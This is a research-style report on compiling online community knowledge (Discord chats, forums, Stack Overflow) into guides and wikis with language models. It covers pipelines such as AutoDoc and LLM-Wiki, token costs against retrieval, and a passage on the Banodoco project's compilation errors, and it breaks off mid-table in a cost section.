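# Compiling Online Community Knowledge into Guides and Wikis with Language Models, and the Risks to the Communities

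## What do online communities know, and who wants to compile it?

An online community is a group of people who talk regularly on a shared forum, question-and-answer site or chat server, usually about one subject, such as a programming library, a game, an illness or a make of car. Over the years, their conversations build up practical knowledge, much of which exists nowhere else. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now read those conversations in bulk and write them up as guides and wikis. In this report, the source community is the people whose posts supply the knowledge, and the compiler is whoever runs the model over those posts. A compiled guide is the resulting lasting document, written from many posts before any reader has asked a question.

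### What the posts contain

Most of this knowledge is small and specific. On Banodoco, a server on the chat application Discord, more than 6,600 members discuss open-source AI tools for making video and images, according to *Transforming the Banodoco Discord into a searchable knowledge base*. *Progress Log* (2026), the diary of a project to compile that server, contains many examples of what they know. Installing version 4.48.0 of one software library fixes a particular error. A parameter called "shift" should be 5 with one kind of add-on file, and more at higher resolutions. A 3090 graphics card can safely make a clip of 81 frames but runs out of memory at 121. One animation tool works better at 12 frames a second than at 24. LTX 2, a video model, cannot show people turning around without what one member called "back-to-front mutation horrors". Manuals rarely cover any of this, because it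 comes from many people trying combinations that no manufacturer planned for.

Online communities also know how institutions behave in practice. *Twitch Third-Party Developers' Support Seeking and Provision Practices on Discord* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on several years of chat from TwitchDev, a volunteer-run server for people who build add-ons for the streaming site Twitch. Members told each other which address to try about a copyright complaint and which questions Twitch's support desk never answers. One advised small streamers against broadcasting at high quality (1080p60) because Twitch does not always convert their video into lighter versions, so viewers with slow connections leave. Such advice mixes technical fact with custom, and people mostly learn it by spending time in the community.

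The share of talk worth keeping varies widely. In *A First Look at Developers' Live Chat on Gitter*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2021) sorted 749 conversations from eight programmers' chat rooms by hand. About 89% concerned the software the room was for, with 29% about how to use its functions and 12% about errors. The sample makes the rooms look slightly more useful than they are, because the researchers had already excluded conversations they found unreadable. The talk is looser on Banodoco, a hobby server. A script flagged 23% of about 50,000 messages from one channel as possible questions, but only 662 messages, little more than 1%, mentioned a fix.

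### Why it gets lost

Where people talk largely decides what a later reader can find.

| Place | Unit | What a later reader sees | What tends to go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer site | One question with rival answers | Usually the best-rated answers first | Discussion, and questions with no clear answer |
| Threaded forum | A titled thread with replies in order | The whole exchange from the first post | The conclusion, which may sit on page 14 |
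| Chat server | A stream of short messages | The latest screenful | Nearly everything older |
| Wiki | One page per topic, which editors overwrite | The current version | The argument behind the text |

Stack Overflow, the best-known question-and-answer site for programmers, keeps its pages tidy by discouraging conversation. *GitHub Discussions* (2021), a study of the forum feature on the code-hosting site GitHub, quotes a user who called Stack Overflow "literally antidiscussion".

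Knowledge in chat, by contrast, is hard to find. Raglianti, Nagy and colleagues (2023), in *On the Rise of Modern Software Documentation*, counted 305 messages an hour on one busy Discord server in mid-2022, enough to push whole conversations out of sight within minutes. Two other servers in their sample had about 550 a day, so the problem is partly a result of popularity. Conversations also overlap, and an answer may come thirty lines below its question, with two unrelated exchanges in between. Keyword search mainly helps people who already know what their problem is called. *The Anatomy of a Successful Student Scrum Team* (2026), summarizing earlier research on developers' use of Discord, reports useful content alongside frequent interruptions and poor searchability.

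Only members of a Discord server can take part in its discussions, as *Teen Vigilance* (2026) explains, and a web search will normally not find what they wrote. The blog post *"stop using Discord" is a very entitled ask* defends projects that use Discord, but accepts the complaints that it requires an account and that a single company's decisions govern everything on the platform. A company can also close its platform, as happened in 2021 with Spectrum, a host for software communities. Spectrum's team left the old conversations online in read-only form, but Raglianti and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees the next host will do the same.

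The visible result is repetition. In *Discord as a Forum*, a feature request on Discord's support site, a user complains that useful messages drift up the timeline and people ask the same questions over and over. Cai and colleagues repeatedly found the same automatic reply in the TwitchDev log, directing people who wanted Twitch's own support desk to the right form. Of the conversations that Shi and colleagues sorted, 24% consisted of a question with no reply. Presumably some of those questions had already been answered further up the timeline.

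People put up with this because chat is fast and sociable. In the chat rooms that Shi and colleagues studied, the first reply came after 220 seconds on average, while the benchmark for a fast answer on Stack Overflow was 439 seconds. The teenage game developers in *Leveling Up Together* (2025) liked Discord because they could talk in real time and easily start their own communities. Discord also added forum channels, which PC Gamer's *After killing internet forums, Discord is bringing them back* describes as essentially old-school forum posts, with a title and comments in order. When it announced them, Discord conceded that interesting discussions in ordinary channels could get "drowned out, hijacked, or abandoned". The Banodoco compilers got richer, better-structured material from forum threads than from chat, though the chat held troubleshooting that never reached the threads.

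### An attempt from 1990

Many communities have started their own wikis, but maintaining them is difficult. Discourse's *the death of community memory* (2025) argues that organisations lose decisions and explanations by leaving them in chat, and recommends storing them somewhere more permanent. Discourse sells forum software, so it stands to gain from this advice, but people had identified the problem long before the company existed.

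Researchers call what goes missing organisational memory, meaning knowledge that a group keeps in a form it can reuse. Ackerman and Malone (1990), in *Answer garden*, proposed building one from users' questions. A user of their system worked down a tree of diagnostic questions towards a stored answer. If there was none, the user typed the question, and the system sent it anonymously to a suitable human expert. The expert replied by email and, if the question was a common one, added it to the tree with its answer. Users got answers and experts got rid of questions they were tired of, so nobody had to be public-spirited.

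Ackerman (1994), in *Augmenting the Organizational Memory*, tested the system on two groups of programmers with a total of 59 potential users. Thirty-five used it, 194 times in all, and sent the experts 121 messages. The database began with about 225 questions and answers on a subject that could have filled thousands, so users often found no answer. They liked asking anonymously. But about a third of those interviewed found the material or the explanations too advanced or too basic, and four of the seven experts wrote longer and more formal replies than users wanted. Several said that a reply was a public "badge" and that they didn't want to look careless in front of strangers. Writing up answers therefore still took work, and that work fell to the people with the least time. The study also ended too early to show whether the experts benefited overall.

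### What language models change

A language model, which can do the writing-up, is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Further training gets it to follow instructions such as "list every fix in these messages". Its context window is the number of tokens it can take into account at once. The models that Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026) picked in October 2025 for *Can AI Guess What You Know?* had windows of about 128,000 to about a million tokens. Banodoco's archive has more than a million messages. At ten tokens per message, it would be about ten times the size of the largest of those windows, so anyone compiling a guide from a long log has to give it to the model in portions.

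Retrieval is another way around the limit. A search step picks out the passages that seem closest to a question, and the model reads only those before it replies. With either method, the model may hallucinate, meaning it produces a fluent statement that nothing in its sources supports. A guide can also be wrong because it accurately repeats a member's mistake, but that is not hallucination.

Retrieval is usually used for on-demand answers, which a model writes when someone asks a question. In a discussion on Discourse's own forum (Discourse, 2025), a man who has run French-language support forums for design software for nearly thirty years describes building such an assistant for AutoCAD users. It worked so well that he wondered whether forums like his would survive it. With a compiled guide, the model reads the material beforehand. In *LLM Wiki*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026)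 writes that with retrieval the model pieces the same facts together again for every question, whereas a wiki keeps the result and the model only has to revise it when new material arrives. He thinks people abandon wikis because upkeep grows faster than the benefit, and that a model reduces the work of upkeep to almost nothing. He describes a pattern, however, and gives no measurements to support that last claim.

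A fixed guide and a question-answering tool can work together. *SearchWiki* (2026) has a model build a wiki first and then search it for answers, and the same layout can take in dialogue. For Banodoco, the compilers found a question-answering tool better for "how much memory do I need for this clip?" and a fixed guide better for browsing and for choosing between models. An error in a guide misleads every reader rather than just the person who asked, but a guide at least has a page that someone can correct. Much of the evidence about harm to communities comes from on-demand answers and does not necessarily apply to guides.

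### The case for compiling

Newcomers have the most obvious need for a guide. Watanabe and Ishimaru describe a new employee who doesn't know which colleague knows what and asks around until something works. Asking can also be embarrassing. In a quarter of Ackerman's interviews, users said the system had helped them ask for something that anyone would be expected to know. With a guide, they wouldn't have to ask at all. A public page also helps non-members with the same problem, who may never have heard of the server or may not want another account.

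Experts also have reason to want this knowledge compiled. One Banodoco member, Kijai, has written 103,556 messages, about a tenth of the archive. Shi and colleagues mapped eight programmers' communities and found that three had networks centred on a single person. They warn that such a community may falter if that person goes quiet. A guide could answer the routine questions and would still be there if the expert left. Taskade already markets a tool that scans Discord channels for resolved questions and files them with a link to the original thread. Its sales page is evidence only of demand, and the relief for experts is plausible but unproven.

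### Three kinds of compiler

Who does the compiling changes what can go wrong, even when the model and the posts are identical.

Sometimes the community itself wants to compile what it knows. In *CHOIR*, Lee, Abbas and colleagues (2025) designed a chatbot for a research lab's group chat. A member points to a message worth keeping, the bot drafts a change to the lab's handbook, and a manager approves or rejects it. If a professor writes that the lab decides whether to submit a paper three months before the deadline, and the bot records one month, the professor is in the chat and can object. The main danger, a modest one, is that the manager, with another queue to check, starts approving changes without reading them.

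The company that runs the platform is in a stronger position because it already has every message and sets the terms of access. Slack, for instance, limits how much of its own history a group can retrieve based on what the group pays. Raglianti and colleagues observed that platform owners are sometimes more eager to share data than the administrators of the communities they host. If a platform owner turned a patients' server into public help pages, messages written for forty regulars would become available to everyone, and an administrator who might have objected would be unable to prevent it.

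An outsider has a community's text but no ongoing relationship with its members. Cai and colleagues copied the chat history of TwitchDev for their study, gathering 45,376 messages from its main channel and analysing the 8,219 that remained after they dropped the short ones. They removed usernames and published findings about the group, which is about as careful as outsiders get, and they were not complete strangers, since two of them visited the server occasionally. Someone else could make the same copy and publish a troubleshooting site with advertisements and no link back. Readers could solve their problems without learning that the server exists, and a member who spotted a dangerous error might have nobody to report it to. The copy could also be used to estimate members' skills. Watanabe and Ishimaru had models do this for individual employees from 27,188 workplace messages. The best model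 was off by about 21 percentage points on average, which is poor for an assessment but good enough to list people to approach.

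## How does a language model turn threads and chat logs into a guide?

A full pipeline for turning posts into a guide has nine stages, some suited to ordinary software and others to a language model. Projects divide the work differently, and small ones skip parts of it.

| Stage | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export | The platform's stored posts | Plain text with author, date and link | Quotations and images disappear |
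| Filtering | All the posts | Posts likely to hold something useful | Short but vital replies ("that fixed it") go too |
| Rebuilding replies | A stream of chat messages | Separate conversations | An answer ends up under the wrong question |
| Extraction | One post or conversation | Single statements, such as a fix or a setting | A narrow tip becomes a general rule |
| Checking | A statement and its post | Statements that the post supports | The post's own mistakes get through |
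| Merging | Statements from many posts | One list without repeats | Tips for two different versions become one |
| Writing pages | The merged list | Pages with headings and links | The model fills a thin section from memory |
| Recording provenance | Statements and links to posts | A source for every statement | Merged text no longer matches any one post |
| Updating | New posts and the existing guide | A revised guide | Old advice stays beside its correction |

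A pipeline has to track provenance, the record of which post, author and date a statement came from, starting with the export. If a program drops the link to a post when it saves the text, no later step can reliably restore it.

### Getting the posts out and in order

Forum software often makes exporting easy if the administrator agrees. *Summarizing Forum Threads Using Large Language Models* describes a program that master's students at Kaiserslautern University of Applied Sciences wrote to summarise threads on Audio Science Review, an audio equipment forum with about 47,000 threads and nearly two million posts. The forum runs on XenForo, which lets other programs request pages if they have a key, and the forum's founder gave the students a read-only key. Their program fetched each thread 20 posts at a time and stripped out the formatting code. Removing that code can make a quoted passage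 look like the new poster's own words, so this step needs care.

Some threads were too long for the model, including one of 528,587 tokens. The students tried models with context windows of more than 100,000 tokens, but found that these produced more false information and interpreted the threads less accurately. They split each thread into batches instead. Llama 3, a model from 2024, summarised each batch and merged the result into a running summary until it had covered the whole thread. Models have improved a great deal since, so the finding about long context windows is probably out of date, but a large archive still has to be split into batches.

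The program recorded which posts each addition came from and linked to them. It could also add new posts to a summary without starting again. However, the merging prompt prohibited the model from removing details, so if someone on page 2 blames a hum on the amplifier and someone on page 40 traces it to a cable, the summary can end up with both explanations.

Chat logs need another step, dialogue disentanglement, to separate overlapping conversations. In *APO-DD*, Takada, Okatsu and colleagues (2026) give a model one message at a time, along with the 50 before it. The model labels the message as either starting a new conversation or continuing a specific earlier one. They chose 50 after looking at 47,500 messages from a support channel for the Ubuntu operating system, where 90% of replies came within 11 messages of what they answered and 99% within 49. A busier server might need more than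 50.

The researchers wanted a small model that could run on a single consumer graphics card, so that private chat need not leave the compiler's computer. With the model they chose, Qwen3.5-9B, only about 41% of the conversations it assembled matched a real one message for message. This test is strict, since one misplaced message counts as a failure, and the model scored between 83 and 95 out of 100 on looser measures of agreement. Larger models can do better. In earlier work, two of the researchers found that Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly beat the older, specialised methods. The small model improved most when they changed the layout of the chat, for instance by adding a list of each conversation's participants. Longer instructions helped less.

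A mistake at this stage is hard to catch later. If a fix ends up in the wrong conversation, anyone who checks the guide against that conversation will find the fix there and accept it.

### AutoDoc's search and extraction

On Stack Overflow, each answer already sits under its question, so there are no conversations to untangle. *Automating API Documentation from Crowdsourced Knowledge* (Kou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoDoc, a system that uses Stack Overflow to write reference pages for APIs. An API (application programming interface) here means a named part of a software library that programmers can call from their code. AutoDoc looks for seven types of knowledge about each API: what it does, the concept behind it, common patterns of use, directives (what to do and what to avoid), performance, the environment it needs, and alternatives to it.

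A program called a dense retriever finds the posts. It converts a query and every post into lists of numbers and picks the posts whose numbers are closest to the query's. Kou and colleagues took an existing retriever trained on general-knowledge questions and trained it further on 144,000 Stack Overflow questions from the previous five years and 175,000 answers with a score of at least 5. Each question's title served as a query, its own answers as correct results, and answers to other questions as wrong ones, so nobody had to label the data by hand. The training, which took two hours on eight graphics processors, taught the retriever to rank correct answers above wrong ones. For each API, AutoDoc then takes the ten highest-ranked answers for each type of knowledge, up to 70 in all.

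Many of the retrieved answers are irrelevant, so the next stage has to discard a lot of them. In a check of ten APIs, 48% of the retrieved answers contained the type of knowledge requested. The figure was 35% before the extra training and 42% for BM25, a much older method that matches keywords.

In that stage GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, reads one answer at a time. The prompt assigns it the role of an expert on APIs, describes the API in a sentence, explains the type of knowledge wanted, gives an example, and then supplies the post. GPT-4o must list any knowledge of that type it can find in the post or infer from it, or reply that there is none. For example, it rejected a post whose author only reported that a bug had turned out to be unrelated to the API.

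Letting a model make inferences is risky. A Stack Overflow user asked whether an Android app could play MP3 files without a file extension, and was told that the MediaPlayer API accepts a file as long as it is still encoded as audio. GPT-4o left out the mention of MP3s and produced a general statement about audio files, which is wrong because MediaPlayer supports only certain formats.

### What AutoDoc's check can catch

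Before processing a statement further, AutoDoc gives GPT-4o the statement and the post it came from, to check whether the knowledge can be extracted from that post. The prompt allows only a yes or no answer. In one of Kou and colleagues' examples, the statement was that a function called readBytes() can waste memory on large inputs. The post was about a different function, so GPT-4o answered no and AutoDoc dropped the statement.

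The statement was sound advice, however. Kou and colleagues found that most of what this step removed was true but missing from the post. It is more dangerous when the step keeps a false claim because the post contains it. One post gave the impression that programs can generate UUIDs, a kind of identification code, without any coordination. This is untrue of version 1 UUIDs, which are built from the computer's network address and the time, but the claim reached the finished page.

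The check therefore tests only faithfulness, meaning whether a statement matches the post it comes from. Checking whether the post itself is correct would require evidence from outside it, such as the official documentation, another member's experience or the result of running the code.

Finally, GPT-4o turns the remaining statements into a short list with a section for each of the seven types, and combines repeats. For example, the fact that a ByteArray is an array of bytes came from three posts but was needed only once on the finished page.

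### How well AutoDoc did

Kou and colleagues tested AutoDoc on 48 APIs from four programming libraries, split evenly among popular, middling and obscure APIs. They compared it with two older tools that select sentences from posts and with GPT-4o using only what it learned in training, under three different prompts. The first two authors graded the statements, which took 102 hours, and counted partly correct ones as wrong. The middle two columns below show shares of the correct statements only.

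| Method | Correct | Not a repeat | Absent from official documents | Statements per API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API caveat (hand-written language patterns) | 18.5% | 91.3% | 40.6% | 24.7 |
| SISE (a small trained classifier) | 18.6% | 90.1% | 43.7% | 25.9 |
| GPT-4o, plain request | 90.4% | 85.9% | 20.6% | 32.0 |
| GPT-4o, with examples | 92.4% | 83.5% | 12.2% | 32.8 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 93.2% | 82.7% | 18.0% | 33.8 |
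| AutoDoc | 96.2% | 93.2% | 34.4% | 21.0 |

The paper's main claim is that AutoDoc's pages are up to 77.7% more accurate, but this figure is the gap in percentage points between AutoDoc and API caveat, a pattern-matching tool from 2018. The gap is 3 points when AutoDoc is compared with GPT-4o reasoning step by step without being given any posts.

The 34.4% of knowledge absent from official documents is also less impressive given the length of the pages. It amounts to about seven correct, undocumented statements per API, against about six for GPT-4o with a plain request. AutoDoc's main advantage over GPT-4o alone is a shorter page with less padding, but the page isn't more complete. On ten APIs, AutoDoc's pages lacked 83% of the correct statements that GPT-4o produced when working step by step.

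Stack Overflow is an unusually favourable test of GPT-4o's memory, because the model had probably read much of the site in training. It can't have memorised posts from a Discord server that was never on the open web. For such a server, asking the model without giving it the posts would presumably work much worse, and a pipeline like AutoDoc's would be more useful. Kou and colleagues didn't test that case.

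They removed parts of AutoDoc to see what each contributed, again on ten APIs. Without the check, the share of correct statements fell from 96% to 92%. Without the final summary, the share of correct statements that weren't repeats fell from 88% to 59%. Replacing GPT-4o with Mistral-7B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, lowered correctness to 85%.

AutoDoc made 38 errors across the 48 APIs. Five repeated a mistake in a post, 14 came from misreading a post, and 19 had no basis in any post, such as a delete() function that Java's LinkedList does not have. Many of those 19 probably arose in the final summary, which was written after the check had run. When the retriever found little about an obscure API, GPT-4o filled the empty sections from memory. Correctness was 99% for popular APIs and 91% for obscure ones. The obvious remedies are to check the finished page again and to tell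 the model to leave a section empty when the posts don't cover it. Both matter for a community guide because readers are most likely to need a guide to things that few people discuss.

Twelve students also compared AutoDoc's pages with those from SISE and those GPT-4o wrote from a plain request, without knowing which was which. On questions such as which page was most helpful, they chose AutoDoc's about 80% of the time. However, they only gave their preferences and did not have to solve a programming problem with the pages. Seven of the twelve wanted documentation made from Stack Overflow posts, and one asked why they shouldn't just read the official documents.

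Two of the students wanted to see the post behind each statement, but AutoDoc could not show it because GPT-4o had dropped the links when it merged and reworded the statements in the final summary. To keep the links, the system would have to attach an identifier to each statement when extracting it and include every identifier in the summary. A sentence combining three posts would then end with three links.

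GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But a check that runs before the last rewrite would still miss any mistakes that rewrite adds.

### Karpathy's wiki pattern

The LLM Wiki pattern, which Karpathy published in April 2026, is mainly about keeping pages up to date after they are written, which AutoDoc does not do. It has three layers. The first is the original documents, which the model may read but never change. The second is the wiki itself, a folder of linked text files, all written by the model. The third is a file called the schema, which contains instructions on how to lay out pages and what to do when new material arrives.

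The model also has three routine operations. To ingest a source, the model reads it, writes a summary page, and revises every page the source affects, which may be 10 or 15. It then updates an index of all the pages and adds a line to a dated log. To answer a question, the model starts from the index, opens the pages it needs and replies with citations. A good answer can become a new page. The third operation is "lint", a programmer's word for an automatic search for mistakes. The model looks for contradictions, outdated claims and pages that nothing links to.

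Karpathy lists Slack threads among the possible sources, but he designed the pattern mainly for personal use. Newton uses it that way for his journalism, as he describes in *An LLM wiki changed how I work*. Karpathy says the index alone is enough to find things in a wiki of about 100 sources and a few hundred pages. He likes to add sources one at a time and read what the model has done with each, which nobody could do with a million chat messages.

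A commenter on his page, lidorshimoni, asked what happens when a model rewrites the same page dozens of times. Each revision may lose some detail, and an invented claim can come to look like established fact. The commenter suggested supporting each claim with a direct quotation from the unedited originals, which would at least give the model something fixed to check the page against.

Another commenter, hmbseaotter, described a way to handle contradictions in which the model compares each new source only with the pages it affects and labels any conflict as soft, hard, or a mismatch of scope. A hard conflict stops the update until a person settles it. The scope label would be useful for community advice, much of which is true only under certain conditions. For example, Banodoco's members recommend different values of "shift" for different video resolutions, and a model that had dropped the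 resolutions would treat those recommendations as contradictory.

### Two tested versions

*Retrieval as Reasoning* (Ming, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM-Wiki, a full system built on this pattern at the Chinese technology company Tencent. For each passage of source text, a model chooses up to five existing pages to revise, then writes the changes. Ordinary code checks the links and format, and the model checks the facts against the cited source. Each page has a one-line summary, a list of facts, links to related pages and references to its sources. It also lists other names for its subject, so that a search for any of them will find the page.

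The system's most original part is its Error Book, a file of past mistakes and their causes. When the model links to a page that doesn't exist, for example, the system adds a rule against doing so to all later prompts. Code repairs broken links after every batch, while the model periodically repairs missing pages, unsupported facts and contradictions. Broken links and badly formed source references made up 58% to 84% of the errors found in four test wikis. Unsupported facts made up 6% to 13%, and contradictions between pages 2% to 7%. The true share of contradictions may be higher, because code can find every broken link but the search for contradictions covers only a sample of pages.

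Ming and colleagues tested the wiki on questions that need facts from more than one page, such as when the father of John V, Prince of Anhalt-Zerbst, died. A plain search finds text about John, but the date is in a passage about his father that may not mention John. In the wiki, John's page links to his father's, and the model follows the link. The researchers scored answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct ones. On three sets of 500 questions, LLM-Wiki scored 0.84, 0.74 and 0.91, compared with 0.76, 0.61 and 0.82 for ordinary dense retrieval.

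Most of this gain seems to come from letting the model search repeatedly. Scores fell by 12 to 14 points out of 100 when the model could search the wiki only once, and by 6 or 7 when it could search repeatedly but had raw passages instead of the wiki. Removing the Error Book lowered them by 3 to 4. On questions that a single document could answer, the wiki was less accurate than the best retrieval system (76% against 78%) because its summaries sometimes left out small details. This is a bad sign for guides to technical communities, where the answer often depends on a small detail.

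The test material was also unlike chat, consisting of Wikipedia passages and works by Chinese prose writers. The system turned 3,440 passages into 5,825 pages, not counting the copies of its sources. A model can easily navigate that many pages, but a person would want a much shorter guide.

*SearchWiki* uses a layout that would suit human readers better. It puts document summaries and pages on topics shared by several documents above the original text, and readers can move from these down to the text itself. The model summarizes each document and chooses its topics in the same step, checking them against a shared list so that it doesn't create the same page twice under two names. For dialogue, each session becomes a short document, and each turn becomes a linked entry within it. The model processes sessions in date order so that later ones can build on the topics already listed.

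*SearchWiki* compared this wiki with simpler arrangements on questions about long documents. A 27-billion-parameter model answered 71% of the questions correctly with the full wiki, 65% with the same tools but only the original pages, and 63% with a single round of dense retrieval. A 9-billion-parameter model scored 64%, 50% and 57%. Without the overviews, then, the smaller model did worse when it explored the pages with tools than when it used the results of a single search. The wiki also did well on tests of memory for past conversations, but those conversations resemble a personal assistant's records more than a channel with hundreds of people talking.

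### Compiling in advance or retrieving on demand

In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, Cochran (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 answer 13 questions about 24 research papers, and a compiled wiki took more tokens than retrieval both to build and to use. Before scoring any answers, he had registered the usual argument for compiling as his prediction, that a wiki takes more tokens to build but fewer per question, and so uses fewer in total after enough questions. Building the wiki took 905 million tokens, compared with 1.4 million to prepare the papers for retrieval. Much of the 905 million was the same text read again, which providers sell at a discount, but even allowing for this the wiki took about 100 times as many. Each question then took about 127,000 tokens with the wiki and 6,000 with retrieval, because the model browsed the wiki page by page and every page it opened added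 tokens, so the gap grew with each extra question.

Cochran's wiki produced better answers to questions that connected several papers. Two other models, acting as judges, scored it 6.6 points higher on a ten-point scale for making such connections, although on only four questions. But retrieval closed about 94% of that gap when it split each question into smaller ones and searched for each separately. The wiki's answers were also nearly twice as long as those from ordinary retrieval, which may have raised its scores. Neither method was clearly better at supporting its claims. Two people checked 100 cited claims, and both found that 78% of those from retrieval were supported. For the wiki's claims, one found 78% supported and the other 86%. This comparison somewhat favors the wiki, because its citations led to its own pages, and a claim could match a page that misreported the paper.

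Wen and Ku (2026), in *Knowledge Compounding*, also found that using the wiki took more tokens than retrieval. Their four questions about a software manual took 47,000 tokens with an existing wiki and an estimated 13,600 with retrieval. One recorded answer took 81 seconds, including about 15 to save it for later, while retrieval took 3.4. They argue that the extra tokens are an investment, since some of them go into pages that later questions can use. One question did take fewer tokens that way. But in their 30-day simulation, the wiki never caught up with retrieval, even when people kept asking about the same things.

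Other results are more favorable to wikis. Ming and colleagues measured answer times of 15 to 27 seconds, about the same as for dense retrieval. Cochran cites a comparison on policy documents in which the wiki used much less text per question than retrieval did, because a search passed the relevant pages straight to the model. The time and text needed to answer from a wiki evidently depend on how the model reads it. Building one takes many tokens either way. *WikiLoop* (2026), which trains a model to write better wikis, needed 185 million tokens for a single collection, and the LLM-Wiki design needed 194 million.

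In all these comparisons a model does the reading, but a person who opens a guide uses no tokens. After the discount for repeated text, Cochran's wiki used the equivalent of about 136 to 162 million tokens. If each visit by a human reader replaced one retrieved answer at 6,000 tokens, it would take roughly 22,000 to 27,000 visits to save that many tokens. A popular public guide could reach that number, but a guide for forty regulars almost certainly couldn't. This estimate excludes the time people spend checking the pages.

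Retrieval stays current more easily because an answer can use a new post as soon as it is in the search index, whereas a guide stays wrong until someone runs an update. None of these studies measured how long a compiled page stays accurate or how well an update corrects it, and Ming and colleagues list the handling of outdated facts among the unsolved problems for large, changing collections. But retrieval can also return an answer from 2021 next to one from last week without indicating that the older one no longer works. A compiler can resolve such conflicts once for all readers, provided the export kept the dates.

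A guide is more consistent because everyone who opens a page sees the same text and can argue about the same sentence, but only until the next rebuild. When Kou and colleagues ran AutoDoc repeatedly on ten APIs, between 94% and 96% of the statements were correct each time, but the average number of statements per page ranged from 18 to 21 between runs, so the content must have changed somewhat. Readers who return for a particular tip may find it reworded or gone. Revising pages in place, as Karpathy proposes, makes sudden changes less likely, but it can let the guide drift gradually, as his commenter described.

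## What happened when volunteers compiled a Discord server?

Nathan Shipley, who publishes notes on open-source AI video tools, started the Banodoco project on 28 January 2026. *Progress Log* covers the project until 6 April, including its spending and several mistakes. The entries refer to Shipley in the third person and mention "user feedback", so an AI coding assistant probably drafted much of the log. The log is good evidence of what the project did and spent, but weaker evidence of how good the guides were, because it contains no outside test of them.

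Toupet (2025) had already published *Banodoco discord #wan_chatter summary*, a model-written summary of one channel that was corrected by hand and carried a warning that it might contain errors. The new project was meant to cover the whole server. Peter, a member who posts as pom, filled a twelve-month gap in the message database, bringing it to 1,046,692 messages from 6,624 members.

### Why Shipley passed over the existing summaries

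Banodoco already had daily summaries. A program gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, 1,000 messages at a time and then cut the results down to the top three to five items. Its instructions put members' new creations first and also favoured posts with many reactions. Shipley at first thought the summaries were news and of little use to someone who was stuck. By that evening, they looked to him like a better starting point than raw chat, because they also contained settings and fixes that were already written up and credited.

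Later that night he found the program's code, and Peter cautioned that older summaries might be wrong. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, checked the summaries for wrong names, unsupported claims and invented details, but it had started less than a week earlier. The summaries also covered only 87 days of a 29-month archive. The next morning Shipley decided to go back to the messages themselves.

### From reply links to portions of 400 messages

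His first method relied on Discord's reply feature. When a member presses "reply", Discord records which message they are answering, so a script can pair the two without guessing which conversation they belong to. In about 50,000 messages from wan_chatter, the main channel for Alibaba's Wan family of video models, the script found 5,605 pairs of questions and replies. But a test on 99 of the pairs yielded only 15 usable items, including three fixes and five tips. The method also missed everything that members shared without being asked, such as a benchmark or a link to a new tool.

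Shipley therefore switched to giving Claude Sonnet the chat in date order, 400 messages at a time. The model sorted what it found into 12 categories: discoveries, troubleshooting, comparisons, tips, news, workflows, settings, concepts, resources, limitations, hardware and community creations. In the prompt, Shipley told it to skip jokes and unsupported claims, and to treat emoji reactions as a sign of quality without relying on them too much. A month of talk about the video model LTX 2 came to about 44,500 messages. Claude extracted 4,345 items from them, roughly one for every ten messages, for $7.65.

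The first guide, *LTX Video 2* (2026), appeared on 1 February with a few dozen of those items but omitted some useful ones. The model had extracted the warning that a 3090 graphics card runs out of memory at 121 frames, but the guide's entry for that card only lists 720p video as "confirmed working". The guide also omits the problem with people turning around. A single remark by a member called boop appears under the heading "Community consensus".

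*Wan Video Ecosystem* (2026) followed two days later, drawing on about 316,000 messages and official documentation. It is a readable page of ten sections, with a list of models to choose from and solutions to more than a dozen common errors.

### The WanAnimate error

After a pause, Shipley adopted Karpathy's wiki pattern in April and had the model compile the extracted items into five longer pages. On 6 April he spot-checked the page on WanAnimate, a model that makes a character in a still picture move like a person in a video. According to the page, users could steer WanAnimate with canny images, which are outlines that software traces from a picture, and depth maps, which record how far away each part of a scene is. Shipley recognised these as features of VACE, another Wan model.

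He confirmed this with NotebookLM, Google's tool for asking questions about a set of documents. This was weak support because he had been preparing the same extracted items for NotebookLM. The developers' own papers are better evidence. In *Wan-Animate* (2025), Alibaba's researchers describe two control signals, a skeleton for body movements and face images for expressions. In *VACE*, Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025) list depth, pose and scribbled drawings among the inputs their model accepts. They don't name canny outlines, but they say the method isn't limited to their list.

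*Progress Log* traces the error to the extraction step. Members often use several models together, and one might write "I used VACE canny with WanAnimate". Extraction reduced this to a single item, "WanAnimate: inverted canny required". The model that later wrote the page received only that item, which contained no sign of the error. Checking the page against the extracted items would not have caught the error, because the two matched.

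This diagnosis is convincing, although the member's sentence in the log is an illustration, with no link to a real message. The mistake had also been public for longer than the April entry suggests. *Wan Video Ecosystem* had said that WanAnimate "uses inverted canny" since 3 February, with no username beside the claim, and still said so in a copy archived in May. Anyone who followed it would have prepared the wrong kind of input. Shipley caught the error because he knew the models. The log doesn't record how many statements he checked, so an error rate can't be calculated from this one error in about 2,300 lines of wiki.

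### Going back to the raw messages

Shipley redesigned the process the same day. He downloaded 286,616 messages from five Wan channels and split them by week. Claude Sonnet would read each week's messages in full and revise the pages they affected, recording the author, channel and date of each claim. An OpenAI model (GPT-5.2 at first, GPT-5.4 by the evening) would then compare every claim with the original messages. According to the log, the second model came from another company because such a model is less likely to approve the first one's mistakes.

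This kind of check could catch the WanAnimate error, because the original message names both models. Like AutoDoc's check, it couldn't catch a member's own mistake about what WanAnimate does, since the new design doesn't compare messages with the developers' documentation.

By that evening the model had compiled seven weeks of conversations. According to the log, the pages were richer and no features were credited to the wrong model. This is weak evidence that the redesign worked, because the GPT-5.4 check still hadn't been done and the process hadn't yet reached the conversations that had caused the trouble. The seven weeks ran from 24 February to 6 April 2025, about five months before Alibaba published WanAnimate.

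The new pages were also very long. Seven weeks of chat became about 15,000 lines, while the whole February guide to Wan had about 1,200. This has happened outside Banodoco too. *Welcome to the LLM World Engine Knowledge Base* introduces more than 63,000 lines of documentation compiled from 12,109 Discord messages and one program's source code, or over five lines per message. A newcomer would probably need a search tool or another model to find anything in either collection.

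### What it cost

The log's table gives the messages and cost for each week, from which the last column here follows.

| Week of 2025 | Messages | Cost | Cost per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96 | $0.23 | $2.40 |
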